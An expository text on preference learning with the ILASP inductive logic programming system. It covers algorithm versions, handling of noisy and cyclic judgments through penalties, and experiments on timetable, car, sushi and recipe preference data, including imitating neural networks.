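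A second experiment measured ILASP2's running time on interview preferences. The target was the two-level list from the nine-slot task, which penalises c1 interviews at a higher priority than crowded days. The timetables had three, four or five days with three slots each, giving 512, 4,096 or 32,768 possible timetables, and ILASP2 received up to 120 randomly generated ordering examples. Law and colleagues ran the tasks with all 184 candidate constraints, then with only the 92 that have positive weights, since the target has no rewards. The running time depended on the number of examples, the size of the timetable and the size of the hypothesis space.

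Leaving out negative weights halves the list of candidates and reduces the number of hypotheses with at most three constraints by a factor of eight, from 1,038,405 to 129,859. A user who knows that a criterion is always a drawback can therefore greatly reduce the search by specifying this in the mode bias.

### From ILASP2i to ILASP4

ILASP2's second program grows with the number of judgments, because each positive example adds a copy of the background and the hypothesis space, and each brave ordering adds two. A benchmark on journey preferences has 386 positive examples and 200 brave orderings, so it would need about 786 copies.

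ILASP2i, published in 2016, avoids running ILASP2 on most of the examples. It starts with the empty hypothesis and finds an example that the hypothesis doesn't cover. It runs ILASP2 on that example to get a new hypothesis, adds an example that the new hypothesis doesn't cover, and runs ILASP2 again on the examples collected so far. It stops when the hypothesis covers every example. If someone judges a hundred pairs and always prefers fewer buses, one of those pairs may be enough. According to Law and colleagues, ILASP2i can be more than a hundred times faster than ILASP2 on tasks with hundreds of examples.

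The method works less well when examples carry penalties, so that ILASP may ignore some of them. One judgment may not justify a longer hypothesis, and ILASP2i may have to add many similar judgments before covering them becomes worthwhile. ILASP3 and ILASP4 address this with what *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* calls coverage constraints, which are conditions on the rules a hypothesis contains. Both versions repeat four steps:

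1. Find the best hypothesis according to the coverage constraints collected so far.
2. Search for an example that this hypothesis fails to cover, although the coverage constraints suggest that it does.
3. Work out a condition that any hypothesis must meet to cover the example and that the current one does not meet.
4. Check which other examples require the same condition.

The fourth step matters only when examples have penalties. If twenty judgments require a weak constraint that penalizes buses, a hypothesis without one immediately incurs the penalties of all twenty.

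The paper's appendix extends the method to weak constraints. For two options and a candidate weak constraint R, let Δ_l(R) be the penalty that R gives the first option at level l minus the penalty it gives the second. If the background has no weak constraints, the first option has the lower cost at level l exactly when

Σ Δ_l(R) < 0, over all R in the hypothesis.

The first option is better if this sum is negative at some level and zero at every higher level. The calculation assumes that each constraint adds its penalty regardless of the others. Identical tails would be counted only once, so the appendix considers only programs in which no two weak constraints can produce the same tail.

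The traveller's judgments from the previous section, that journey P (one bus) is better than Q (two buses) and Q better than R (one dangerous walk), make a small example. Suppose there are four candidate constraints, each with weight 1: a penalty on danger at level 2 or 1 (D2, D1) and a penalty on buses at level 2 or 1 (B2, B1). Their differences are:

| Judgment | D2 | B2 | D1 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
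| P better than Q | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Q better than R | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The search starts with the empty hypothesis, which ties P and Q. To cover the first judgment, a hypothesis must contain B2 or B1. Suppose the solver tries B1 next. B1 ranks R above Q, so the second judgment fails. To cover that judgment, a hypothesis must contain D2 without B2, or D1 without any of the other three. Only hypotheses with D2 and B1 and without B2 meet both conditions, and the shortest is {D2, B1}, which puts danger above buses. In step 1, the solver finds this hypothesis without reasoning about any journeys, because the conditions refer only to the four candidates.

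ILASP3 and ILASP4 differ in step 3. ILASP3 computes a condition that a hypothesis meets exactly when it covers the example. For a cautious ordering, this can require considering every possible pair of answer sets. ILASP4 takes one wrongly ordered pair and requires a hypothesis to order it correctly or to remove one of its answer sets, much as ILASP2 does with a violating pair. The same example may come up again in a later round, but each round usually takes less computation. With brave orderings and only weak constraints to learn, both versions compute the same conditions.

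The appendix compares the versions on five tasks. In the first three, ILASP learns an academic's interview preferences from 200 orderings. In the fourth, it learns how an agent may move through a grid and which routes are better. The fifth is the journey benchmark, which has 117 candidate constraints.

| Task | ILASP2i | ILASP3 | ILASP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, 3 days | 10.14 s | 17.01 s | 3.83 s |
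| Interviews, 4 days | 29.04 s | 36.16 s | 5.17 s |
| Interviews, 5 days | 53.84 s | 22.63 s | 6.55 s |
| Agent in a grid | 84.51 s | 63.38 s | 38.63 s |
| Journeys | 1.35 s | 2.92 s | 1.54 s |

The ILASP4 column shows ILASP4a, the variant that looks for the shortest conditions. A second variant, ILASP4b, came within four seconds of it on every task. ILASP4 is clearly faster on the interview tasks, which include 67 to 90 cautious orderings, but not on the journey tasks, where each option has a single answer set. For a few hundred consistent judgments between concrete options, all three versions are fast enough to run while the person waits.

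The choice of ILASP version matters more when some labels are wrong. In a task about graphs with 5% of the labels wrong and no ordering examples, ILASP2i took 237 seconds on 60 examples and failed to finish within 30 minutes on 120, while ILASP4a took 9 and 25 seconds. For brave orderings, ILASP can also pass conditions from one example to others in step 4. For cautious orderings, Law found that this took more time than it saved.

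ILASP4 is the current generation, and D'Asaro runs it in his 2026 tutorial with the option `--version=4`. The older algorithms remain available.

### Why FastLAS cannot replace ILASP here

All of these versions work poorly with very large hypothesis spaces because they start by generating the whole space. Every extra condition, weight or priority level in the mode bias adds candidates that ILASP must generate before it processes any judgments.

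FastLAS avoids this step. It uses the examples to compute a small set of candidate rules that is certain to contain an optimal solution, then searches only that set. D'Asaro demonstrates the difference using a mode bias with one head, `flies`, and two conditions, `winged` and `penguin`. ILASP lists ten candidate rules, while FastLAS, given one example, keeps a single candidate.

Ordering examples do not fit this approach. FastLAS looks for rules that would derive the right conclusions in each example, but a weak constraint derives no conclusions. Whether it is useful depends on the two situations being compared and on the other penalties in the hypothesis. FastLAS 2.2.0, the version in D'Asaro's tutorial, therefore supports neither ordering examples nor weak constraints.

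D'Asaro's alternative is to ask which items a person likes instead of which of two items is better. He illustrates it with six invented items modelled on a well-known data set of sushi preferences:

| Items | Type | Oiliness | Liked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2 | Seafood | 4, 3 | Yes |
| s3, s4 | Seafood | 1, 0 | No |
| s5, s6 | Maki | 4, 3 | No |

FastLAS learns that the person likes an item if it is seafood and has an oiliness of at least 3. It chooses 3 because that is the lowest value among the liked items, although a threshold of 2 would fit equally well. The rule is easy to read but does not rank s1 against s2, or any two of the disliked items. Learning the rule also requires knowing whether the person likes each item, which can't be inferred from a preference for s1 over s3.

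A user could keep the pairs by describing both options in one context and having FastLAS learn when the first is better. But the learned rules may not produce a ranking. Suppose the first journey is better under one rule if it has fewer buses, and under another if it involves less walking. If one journey has two buses and no walking, and the other has one bus and a two-kilometre walk, the rules make each better than the other. Weak constraints cannot produce this contradiction.

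Law wrote in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* that he aimed to combine the two lines of work, so that ILASP would no longer need to compute the whole hypothesis space.

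## Mistakes, cycles and disagreement in the judgments

People make mistakes when they compare options, change their minds and disagree with one another. Their judgments may then fit no list of priorities at all, even if each of them seems reasonable. Suppose a traveller compares three new journeys:

| Journey | Metres walked | Buses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 3 | 30 |
| B | 400 | 1 | 40 |
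| C | 600 | 2 | 20 |

In each pair, the traveller picks the journey that does better on more criteria. A beats B on walking and time, B beats C on walking and buses, and C beats A on buses and time. The three judgments form a cycle, so no set of weak constraints reproduces all of them.

### Why a cycle has no solution

Weak constraints always rank options transitively. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so the traveller's third judgment cannot also hold. Adding conditions, weights or levels to the mode bias does not change this.

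In 2015, Law and colleagues proved two theorems about when a learning task without variables has a solution. One lists conditions that every solvable task meets, and the other lists conditions that together guarantee a solution if the hypothesis space is unrestricted.

| Subject | Every solvable task meets this | Together, these guarantee a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Every positive example fits at least one model of the background (a set of statements that satisfies all its rules) | The same |
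| Overlapping examples | No positive example extends a negative one | No positive example extends any other example, positive or negative |
| Cycles | The cautious orderings contain no cycle | The brave and cautious orderings together contain no cycle |

One example extends another if it has all the other's inclusions and exclusions. If a positive example extends a negative one, every answer set that matches the positive example also matches the negative one, so no program can satisfy both. Overlap between positive examples can also make a task unsolvable. In the farmer's task, a cautious ordering that puts the best option above "a fish but no cat" has no solution, even though it isn't part of a cycle, because the best option fits both descriptions.

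The theorems differ for brave cycles because a brave ordering needs only one pair of answer sets to hold. In the earlier example of two coins with a penalty for each tail, the program bravely respects an ordering that ranks matching coins above differing ones, because the matching coins may both be heads. It also bravely respects the reverse ordering, because they may both be tails. These two orderings form a cycle but don't conflict, because they concern different outcomes.

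Each of the traveller's journeys has only one answer set, so the brave and cautious readings coincide, and a cycle in the judgments rules out a solution under either.

A cycle in the judgments does not depend on the mode bias, so the user can look for one before running ILASP by drawing an arrow from the better to the worse option in each judgment and following the arrows. This check helps distinguish a cycle from a mode bias that is too narrow, which also leaves a task without a solution but needs a different remedy.

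Some cycles disappear when the user describes the situations more fully. In an example from Law's thesis, a traveller prefers one journey to another when it rains and has the opposite preference otherwise. The two judgments contradict each other unless the user adds `raining` to the contexts of one pair. If the first journey is a bus ride and the second a long walk, a level 2 constraint against buses when it isn't raining and a level 1 constraint on walking distance then reproduce both judgments.

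*Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* uses a survey in which 60 people each compared all 45 pairs of ten cars, and some gave answers that broke transitivity. ILASP can learn from such a person only by leaving some of their answers unexplained.

### Penalties and the score

ILASP does this with penalties, and looks for the hypothesis with the lowest score. In the 2018 paper, every penalty is either a positive integer or infinite, and the score of a hypothesis H on a task T is

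S(H, T) = |H| + Σ penalty(e), over all examples e that H does not cover

where |H| is its length. H is a solution if its score is finite, so every solution must cover the examples with infinite penalties. Law and colleagues proved that checking a hypothesis and deciding whether a solution exists stay in the same complexity classes as before.

The score settles the traveller's cycle by giving up one judgment. Suppose each judgment has a penalty of 1, the number of minutes is a single fact about each journey, and walking distance takes two conditions, as in earlier sections:

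| Hypothesis | Length | Judgments it fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer metres walked | 2 | C over A | 3 |
| Fewer buses | 1 | A over B | 2 |
| Fewer minutes | 1 | B over C | 2 |
| Empty | 0 | All three | 3 |

ILASP returns either the constraint on buses or the one on minutes, but never the one on walking, because that takes one more condition to write. So the judgment ILASP gives up depends on the vocabulary, not on where the traveller was least sure. If the traveller is more certain about A over B and the user raises that judgment's penalty to 2, the constraint on buses scores 3 and the one on minutes wins. Law's thesis suggests using penalties to express confidence in this way but does not pursue the idea, because one would first have to define what confidence in an example means.

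When every penalty is finite, ILASP always returns a hypothesis, even if the judgments contain a cycle, because every hypothesis has a finite score, including the empty one. The user has to check which judgments that hypothesis fails to satisfy.

Some other learning systems require an estimate of the noise in advance. HYPER/N, for example, takes the proportion of wrong examples as an input. ILASP needs no such estimate, but the user still decides, by setting the penalties, how many extra conditions a judgment is worth. An example in Law's thesis has 98 cases of equal weight, and the only useful rule is a single fact that fits 50 of them. The fact scores 49, which is 1 for its length plus 48 for the cases it gets wrong. The empty hypothesis gets the other 50 wrong and scores 50, so the fact wins with the lower score. If the cases had split 49 to 49, the empty hypothesis would have won by 49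 to 50.

### Sincere exceptions

The same arithmetic can remove a real priority. Suppose a traveller judges twelve pairs of daytime journeys and always chooses the one with fewer buses. In four of these pairs, the chosen journey includes a walk through a dangerous area. A thirteenth pair is at night, and here the traveller chooses two buses over one bus and a dangerous walk. Covering this judgment as well takes an extra constraint with two conditions:

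```
:~ bus(L). [1@1, L]
:~ danger(L), night. [1@2, L]
```

The twelve daytime judgments each have a penalty of 1. The right-hand columns give the scores for three possible penalties on the night judgment:

| Hypothesis | Length | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer buses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer buses, but no dangerous walks at night | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No dangerous walks at any time, then fewer buses | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

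With a penalty of 1, the exception adds 2 to the hypothesis length and avoids 1 penalty point, so it raises the score by 1 and ILASP leaves it out. With a penalty of 2 the hypotheses tie, and with a penalty of 3 ILASP keeps the exception. In general, an extra constraint with k conditions lowers the score only if it avoids more than k penalty points.

The score is the same whether an answer is careless or sincere. The traveller may have clicked on the wrong journey, or may care most about avoiding dangerous streets after dark. A reader of the one-line result would conclude that the traveller accepts dangerous walks at night to take one fewer bus.

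Law and colleagues met this problem in a test on video data, where the task was to learn when two people start or stop meeting. The group of people meeting changed in only 22 of the 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, so they gave each of those 22 cases a penalty of 100. With a penalty of 1, they write, ILASP3 would probably have treated the changes as noise and learned nothing. They could do this because they knew that the rare cases mattered, but someone collecting a person's preferences may not know which answers are important.

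Asking further questions is a better way to find out whether the judgment was a slip than raising its penalty by hand. If the traveller judges two more night pairs and again avoids the dangerous walks, the three judgments together carry 3 penalty points, enough to justify the exception. A slip is less likely to happen three times in the same circumstances. Entering the same answer three times would affect the score equally, because ILASP counts every copy separately, but it would add no evidence.

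Raising all penalties together makes ILASP more likely to fit mistakes as well as exceptions. With a penalty of 100 on every judgment, a single wrong click would justify any constraint of fewer than 100 conditions that accommodates it. The trade-off between constraint length and penalties also doesn't depend on the number of judgments. A constraint with three conditions is worth adding if it accommodates four judgments with a penalty of 1 that would otherwise be missed, whether the person made 20 judgments or 2,000. In the larger set, four mistakes are more likely to share a pattern by chance.

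Sincere ties can cause a stranger loss. Suppose someone can't tell a walk of 400 metres from one of 450, or 450 from 500, and so on up to 1,000 metres, but clearly prefers 400 metres to 1,000. This gives twelve judgments of equality and one strict preference, which together form a cycle, because the equalities require 400 and 1,000 metres to have the same cost. Suppose each judgment has a penalty of 1:

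| Hypothesis | Length | Judgments it fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer metres walked | 2 | All 12 ties | 14 |
| No walks over 700 metres | 3 | The tie between 700 and 750 | 4 |
| Empty | 0 | The strict preference | 1 |

ILASP returns the empty hypothesis, which represents the person as indifferent to walking. It discards only the strict preference, which is the clearest of the thirteen judgments. The user can avoid this by entering fewer near ties or by giving the strict preference a higher penalty. A penalty of 5 is enough, since the empty hypothesis then scores 5 and the hypothesis with a threshold at 700 metres scores 4.

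### A test with wrong labels

In their 2018 paper, Law and colleagues tested how well ILASP3 recovers preferences when some of the judgments are wrong. They used simulated journeys whose legs had a mode of transport (bus, car, walking or bicycle), a distance of up to 20,000 metres and a random crime rating from 1 to 5. For each task they picked a target list of one to three weak constraints and used it to label pairs of journeys, half of which were strict preferences and half ties. They then corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels, turning "better" into "worse" and "equal" into "not equal".

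ILASP3 received up to 200 of these pairs, each with a penalty of 1, and Law and colleagues averaged the results over 50 tasks for each setting. Accuracy was the share of new pairs that the learned list ordered the same way as the target. With 20% of the labels wrong, average accuracy was over 90%, close to the accuracy with 5% wrong. With 200 pairs and 20% wrong labels, a run took just over 60 seconds on average.

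The results were so close that Law and colleagues suspected the test might be too easy. If accuracy stayed high at any level of noise, the hypothesis space might contain almost only accurate hypotheses. They therefore raised the share of wrong labels to 40%, with up to 100 pairs, and average accuracy fell to just under 80%.

The score explains why ILASP3 did well. With 200 pairs and 20% wrong labels, the target list fails 40 judgments. It has at most three constraints of up to three conditions each, so its length is at most 9 and its score at most 49. To beat it, another list has to satisfy some of the 40 wrong labels without failing as many of the 160 right ones. A short constraint rarely does this, because random errors have no common pattern.

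Human mistakes are probably less random. The same feature may confuse people every time, or they may answer carelessly whenever two options look similar. If the mistakes share a pattern, a short constraint can reproduce them, and ILASP will learn the mistake as a preference. In an extreme case from the same paper, Law and colleagues flipped up to 90% of the labels on several standard tasks without preferences. Once the wrong labels outnumbered the right ones, ILASP3 tended to learn the opposite of the intended concept, such as "greater than or equal to" instead of "less than". Law and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, because the examples then support the opposite concept.

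The same thing happens with a person's preferences if the user confuses the operators `<` and `>`, since this reverses every strict judgment. If the mode bias allows negative weights, ILASP can return the reversed priorities without incurring any penalty.

The journey test also favoured ILASP3 because every target came from the hypothesis space, so a correct hypothesis was always available. These results date from 2018. Later versions of ILASP should be faster on such tasks, but not much more accurate, because they minimise the same score.

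### Several judges

Judgments from several people can conflict even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose Ines wants to walk as little as possible, Jonas wants to take few buses, and Karin wants to arrive early. They rank the three journeys from the start of this section:

| Person | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Jonas | B, C, A | B | B | C |
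| Karin | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | None | A | B | C |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The three majority verdicts form the same cycle as the lone traveller's judgments, so if the user enters them, ILASP has to leave one of them unsatisfied.

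The user could instead pool all nine individual judgments, with a penalty of 1 each. Any strict ranking fails at least four of them:

| Shared constraint | Length | Judgments it fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer metres walked | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fewer buses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer minutes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With these constraints to choose from, ILASP adopts either Jonas's or Karin's priorities for the whole group. It passes over Ines's only because her criterion takes one more condition. If the user defined the distance walked as a single fact in the background knowledge, all three constraints would tie. The output is one line about buses or minutes. It doesn't show the disagreement or how ILASP chose between the criteria, so a reader could easily take it for a consensus.

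Learning one hypothesis for each person avoids the conflict. Ines, Jonas and Karin each get a single constraint that reproduces all their own judgments. Law and colleagues did this with real data, learning separately from each person's answers in the car survey.

Learning a separate hypothesis for each person leaves fewer judgments per hypothesis, which makes sincere exceptions harder to detect. Suppose three people all avoid dangerous walks at night, but each has judged only one night pair. In each person's hypothesis, the exception would avoid 1 penalty point but add 2 points to the total score, so ILASP drops it all three times. If the judgments are pooled, the exception avoids 3 penalty points and still adds only 2, so ILASP keeps it. Pooling also helps against slips, because other people's correct answers outweigh them.

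Pooling has the opposite effect on a priority that only one person holds. Suppose ten people each judge ten pairs in which one journey has fewer buses and the other a shorter walk. Nine of them always choose fewer buses and one always chooses the shorter walk. A shared constraint on buses contradicts 10 of the 100 judgments, and one on walking contradicts 90. ILASP therefore treats the tenth person's answers as errors, at a rate of 10%, although they are consistent with one another. Learning from those answers separately yields a constraint on walking distance with a score of 2.

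A person's influence in a pool also depends on how many pairs they judge. If Ines judges 30 pairs and the others judge 10 each, her judgments carry as much weight as those of three other people. The user can correct this with penalties, such as 1 for each of her judgments and 3 for each of theirs. Law and colleagues made a similar correction for tasks with unequal numbers of positive and negative examples.

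A compromise is to record who made each judgment. The user adds a fact such as `judge(ines)` to the contexts and allows it as a condition in the mode bias. One program can then hold a shared priority and personal exceptions to it:

```
:~ minutes(M). [M@1, M]
:~ judge(jonas), leg_mode(L, bus). [1@2, L]
:~ judge(ines), leg_mode(L, walk), leg_distance(L, D). [D@2, L, D]
```

These constraints reproduce all nine judgments with a length of 6. With a penalty of 1 for each judgment, ILASP still leaves some judgments unsatisfied, because the single constraint on buses scores only 5. With a penalty of 2, that constraint scores 9, so ILASP chooses the program above. The program's first line applies to anyone without a personal exception, so a new traveller would get Karin's priorities without having judged any pairs.

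Separate or personalised lists still do not give the group a joint ranking. Combining the three people's lists in asprin with `pareto` would leave every pair among A, B and C unranked, because each journey beats each of the others on someone's list. If the three have to travel together, they need another rule for choosing, such as a vote with a tie-break or an agreed weighting of one person's walking against another's waiting.

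## Tests on simulated and real preferences

Researchers have tested how well ILASP learns preferences from simulated judges and from real people. A simulated judge follows a known list of weak constraints, so researchers can compare the learned list with the true one. With real people, researchers have only the answers, so they usually hold some back and check whether a list learned from the rest predicts them.

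### Interview timetables, 2015

The first experiments by Law and colleagues used the nine-slot interview timetable. For each test they picked a random target list of one to three of the 184 candidate weak constraints, discarding any list that ranked all 512 timetables equally. They generated ordering examples that agreed with the target. An example that held for every matching pair of timetables became a cautious ordering, and any other became a brave one. ILASP2 learned a list that reproduced all the examples, and they compared it with the target on all 130,816 pairs of timetables. They used 100 targets and 20 sets of examples for each, so every average covers 2,000 learning tasks.

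With about ten examples, the learned lists agreed with the targets on about 90% of the pairs. Examples were useful only if they specified more than half of the nine slots, and most useful at around 90%, or eight slots. A description that fixes eight slots matches two timetables, so an ordering between two such descriptions covers four pairs. If each description fixes only four slots, it matches 32 timetables, and the ordering covers 1,024 pairs. Some of those pairs will usually go the other way, so the ordering can only be brave. A brave ordering has to hold for only one of the pairs, so it excludes very few hypotheses. Occasionally a vaguer ordering does hold for every pair, and it is then more useful than a precise one, which is why the best examples left a little unspecified.

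The test design favoured ILASP. Every target came from the same 184 constraints that ILASP searched, so a correct answer was always available. The simulated academic never made a mistake, unlike the simulated travellers in the previous section, and also knew which orderings were cautious. To give the same information about two descriptions with five slots each, a real academic would have to be sure of up to 256 comparisons. Agreement on 90% of the pairs also doesn't mean that ILASP found the academic's own constraints.

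### Cars and sushi, 2018

In *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, Law and colleagues used real people's preferences from two surveys. The car survey mentioned earlier has 45 judgments on ten cars from each of 60 people. The cars differed in body type (sedan or SUV), transmission (manual or automatic), engine capacity (five sizes from 2.5 to 6.2 litres) and fuel (hybrid or not). In the sushi survey, people ranked ten kinds of sushi, which also gives 45 pairs per person, and Law and colleagues used the first 60 people. They described each kind of sushi by its style, a major and a minor food group, its oiliness, its price, how often people eat it and how often shops sell it. The numerical attributes could serve as weights, so a constraint could express a preference for more or less oily sushi.

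ILASP3 learned a separate list for each person and could leave some of their answers unexplained for a penalty. Everyone in the sushi survey gave a consistent ranking, unlike some people in the car survey, but the seven attributes might still omit something a person cared about.

For both data sets they split each person's 45 judgments into ten parts, learned from nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They compared the results with figures that Qomariyah and Kazakov published in 2017 for three other methods. Two of these, the support vector machine and the decision tree, are standard machine-learning methods. The third, Aleph, is an older ILP system, which learned rules for when one item is better than another.

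| Method | Cars, some pairs held back | Cars, one whole car held back | Sushi, some pairs held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 83.2% | | 76% |
| Decision tree | 74.7% | | 81% |
| Aleph | 72.9% | | 78% |
| ILASP3 | 88.0% | 86.3% | 84% |

ILASP3 was the most accurate method on both data sets. Law and colleagues suggest two explanations for its lead over Aleph. Aleph may return a hypothesis that is not the best available, and weak constraints can express preferences that Aleph's rules cannot. The results don't show whether one or both of these explain the lead.

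Law and colleagues point out a flaw in testing on single held-back pairs, which is that the missing judgment often follows from the others by transitivity. In a complete ranking of ten items, 36 of the 45 pairs have at least one other item between them. A program using only transitivity could therefore work out about 77% of the held-back pairs. If it guessed the rest, it would be right about 88% of the time, more often than any of the four methods. It could only guess how an eleventh kind of sushi would rank, so this test is a poor measure of how well a learned list extends to new items.

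The middle column comes from a harder test that avoids the flaw. Law and colleagues held back all nine judgments that involved one car, learned from the 36 judgments on the other nine cars, and predicted how the person would compare the missing car with each of the others. ILASP3 was right 86.3% of the time on this test, where transitivity alone gives no help. They had no figures for the other methods on this test. The four attributes allow only 40 different cars, so the missing car was never very different from the ones the person had judged.

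For one person, ILASP3 learned this list from one of the training sets:

```
:~ fuel(2). [1@4]
:~ body(1), transmission(2). [-1@3]
:~ engine_cap(V0). [V0@2, V0]
:~ body(1). [-1@1]
```

The codes stand for non-hybrid fuel, a sedan body and an automatic transmission. According to this list, the person wants a hybrid above all, then an automatic sedan, then a small engine, and finally a sedan. The list ranks an automatic hybrid sedan with a 6.2-litre engine above every hybrid that isn't an automatic sedan, however small its engine. The last line matters only when comparing a manual sedan with an SUV that has the same fuel type and engine size, because the second line already separates automatic sedans from other cars. Very few of the 45 pairs can have tested the last line, or the order of the two lines above it, so the 88% average is mostly evidence for the upper part of such lists.

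Another problem is that the sushi attributes include how often people eat or buy each kind, which measures its popularity. A constraint that rewards popularity can predict many people's rankings without identifying what any of them likes about the food.

### From support vector machines to neural networks

D'Asaro and others then used ILASP to learn from the answers of hard-to-interpret models instead of people's answers. According to Fossemò and colleagues, this work began in 2020 with support vector machines, which classify cases by drawing a boundary between them. ILASP produced weak constraints that imitated these models both globally, with one list for all pairs, and locally, with a list covering only pairs similar to a given pair. Such a list could reveal a systematic bias in a model even when its training data is unavailable.

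Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2022) moved from support vector machines to neural networks in *Using Inductive Logic Programming to globally approximate Neural Networks for preference learning*, and collected the recipe data for that study. They acknowledged that they did not imitate the networks very well, but thought their ways of reducing the running time were promising. The 2026 study uses the final version of that data.

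### The recipe survey

The 100 recipes are the most popular savoury dishes on the Italian website GialloZafferano. Fossemò and colleagues describe each one by its course, cost, difficulty, preparation time, ingredients and cooking methods. They sorted the 277 ingredients into 36 classes, such as dry pasta, and the classes into 12 broader groups, such as pasta. Each of the 54 people filled in one of ten questionnaires, each covering 21 recipes.

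Each person sorted three lists of ten recipes, because the survey tool could only handle lists of up to ten items. Any two of the lists had three recipes in common. Together the lists contained 126 of the 210 pairs, nine of them twice, and a program inferred the order of the other 84 by transitivity where it could. It labelled a pair "uncertain" if the lists left its order open or if the person had sorted it in opposite ways in two lists. On average, 17.44% of a person's pairs, or about 37, were uncertain, so the program inferred an average of at least 47 of each person's 210 labels.

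The program that Fossemò and colleagues give treats uncertain pairs as ties by turning each uncertain label into an ordering with `=`. But a person may clearly prefer one of two recipes that never shared a list. ILASP then has to fit a tie that the person never expressed or incur a penalty for not fitting it.

Each person had a separate neural network, trained on 157 of the 210 pairs and tested on the other 53. The network chose among three labels: first recipe preferred, second recipe preferred, or uncertain. Average accuracy across all 54 people was 82.72%. The split was by pair, so transitivity links many test pairs to the training pairs, as in the sushi test.

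The ILASP experiments cover only the ten people whose networks were most accurate. The recorded features presumably capture these people's tastes well, so the results are likely to be better than they would be for an average participant.

ILASP also used the 12 ingredient groups, while the networks used the 36 classes, so ILASP could not tell beef, pork and rabbit apart. Its mode bias allowed one feature per constraint, optionally together with the recipe's course. The survey asked people to name combinations that they rate differently from the parts, such as fried fish for someone who likes both fish and frying. ILASP could not have learned such an exception, because no candidate constraint mentions two ingredients, two cooking methods, or one of each.

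### How well the lists matched the networks

For the global test, Fossemò and colleagues sampled 45, 105 or 190 pairs of recipes and used a person's network to label them. ILASP learned a list from these labels. They then measured the list's fidelity, meaning how often it agreed with the network, on 105 further pairs.

Running time was the main obstacle, so they tried two ways to simplify the input. Both rely on principal component analysis, a method that replaces a set of features with weighted mixtures of them, called components, ordered by how much of the variation in the data each one captures. In the indirect version, ILASP received only the original features that weigh most in the leading components. In the direct version, it received the components themselves. The table compares the full set of features with the 15 that the indirect version selected from the first eight components,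 and with the first ten components:

| Training pairs | Input to ILASP | Fidelity | Average time | Constraints per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | All features | 66.6% | 72 s | 3.5 |
| 45 | 15 features | 68.2% | 64 s | 3.8 |
| 45 | 10 components | 70.2% | 5 s | 1.6 |
| 105 | All features | 71.6% | 1 h 42 min | 5.0 |
| 105 | 15 features | 73.7% | 16 min | 4.9 |
| 105 | 10 components | 72.4% | 13 s | 1.6 |
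| 190 | All features | 65.0% | 6 h 10 min | 5.0 |
| 190 | 15 features | 65.8% | 1 h 53 min | 5.0 |
| 190 | 10 components | 69.3% | 25 s | 1.8 |

Fidelity was around 70% and did not improve steadily with more data. Fossemò and colleagues found that the sample of 105 pairs happened to resemble the networks' training data more closely than the sample of 190 did. They suspect that the networks made more errors on the unfamiliar pairs, which would have given ILASP less consistent labels to learn from.

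They describe the running time as growing exponentially with the number of pairs. With the full set of features, the average time rises 84-fold from 45 to 105 pairs, then 3.6-fold from 105 to 190. Time also grew exponentially with the setting `#maxp`, which they varied from 1 to 5. In the 2017 manual's example, this setting fixes the number of priority levels. One part of their paper uses it that way, but another calls it the maximum number of weak constraints. The two descriptions coincide if ILASP may use only one constraint per level, as under the ILASP3 option mentioned earlier. The averages of exactly 5.0 constraints in the table suggest such a cap.

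Raising `#maxp` from 1 to 5 increased fidelity by about 11 to 13%, while precision and recall generally fell by 2 to 9%. Fossemò and colleagues thought 4 was the best compromise with running time but used 5 because they were interested in more complex lists.

It is unclear how good a fidelity of 70% is, because they do not give the formula. In their global tests, precision and recall were only between 35 and 50%. They explain a similar gap for the networks by noting that accuracy also counts true negatives. If they scored fidelity this way, separately for each of the three labels, a wrong answer would still be right about the one label that neither the list nor the network chose. A fidelity of 70% would then mean that the list gave the network's answer for 55% of the pairs, and random guessing among the three labels would score 56%. If fidelity is the share of matching answers, guessing would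 score 33%. The low precision and recall fit the separate scoring, but they could also come from lists that rarely predict a tie.

### Imitating the network around one pair

In the local test, Fossemò and colleagues explained each of 100 pairs per person separately. For each pair, they made copies with random noise added to the recipes' features, had the network label the copies, ran ILASP on them, and tested the resulting list on the original pair. With 105 copies, moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.1) and the 15 selected features, fidelity was 86.1%. It was 94.2% when the features were chosen from 17 components instead of eight.

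With very little noise (0.001), fidelity rose to 98%, but the task was almost trivial because nearly all the copies had the same label as the original. The lists contained a single constraint on average. Such a list gives the right answer for the pair but explains little about why the network chose it.

In 5 to 10% of cases ILASP returned an empty list, mostly because nearly all the copies had the label "uncertain". Fossemò and colleagues left these cases out because they considered it unclear how to test an empty list. But an empty list can be tested, since it predicts that every pair is tied. They also wanted ILASP to give priority to copies close to the original, and set each copy's penalty to its distance from the original. As they state it, this rule does the opposite, because ILASP tries hardest to satisfy the examples with the largest penalties.

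Local explanations are also slow to compute. With 190 copies, explaining each pair took 402 seconds on average, so the 105 pairs of the global test would take almost 12 hours, compared with under two hours for a global list that covers them all.

### Learning from people's own pairs

How well a list matches a network is only indirect evidence of how well it matches a person. If a list agrees with a network on 70% of a set of pairs, and the network agrees with the person on 83% of them, the list could agree with the person on anywhere from 53% to 87%. Fossemò and colleagues therefore also ran ILASP on the people's own labels, using 157 pairs for training and 53 for testing. This is their most direct test of whether ILASP can turn judged pairs into a list of priorities.

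| Input to ILASP | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Average time | Constraints per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features | 77.5% | 49.0% | 50.9% | 43 h | 5.0 |
| 5 components | 71.4% | 42.1% | 37.0% | 6 s | 1.7 |
| 10 components | 71.8% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 25 s | 1.9 |
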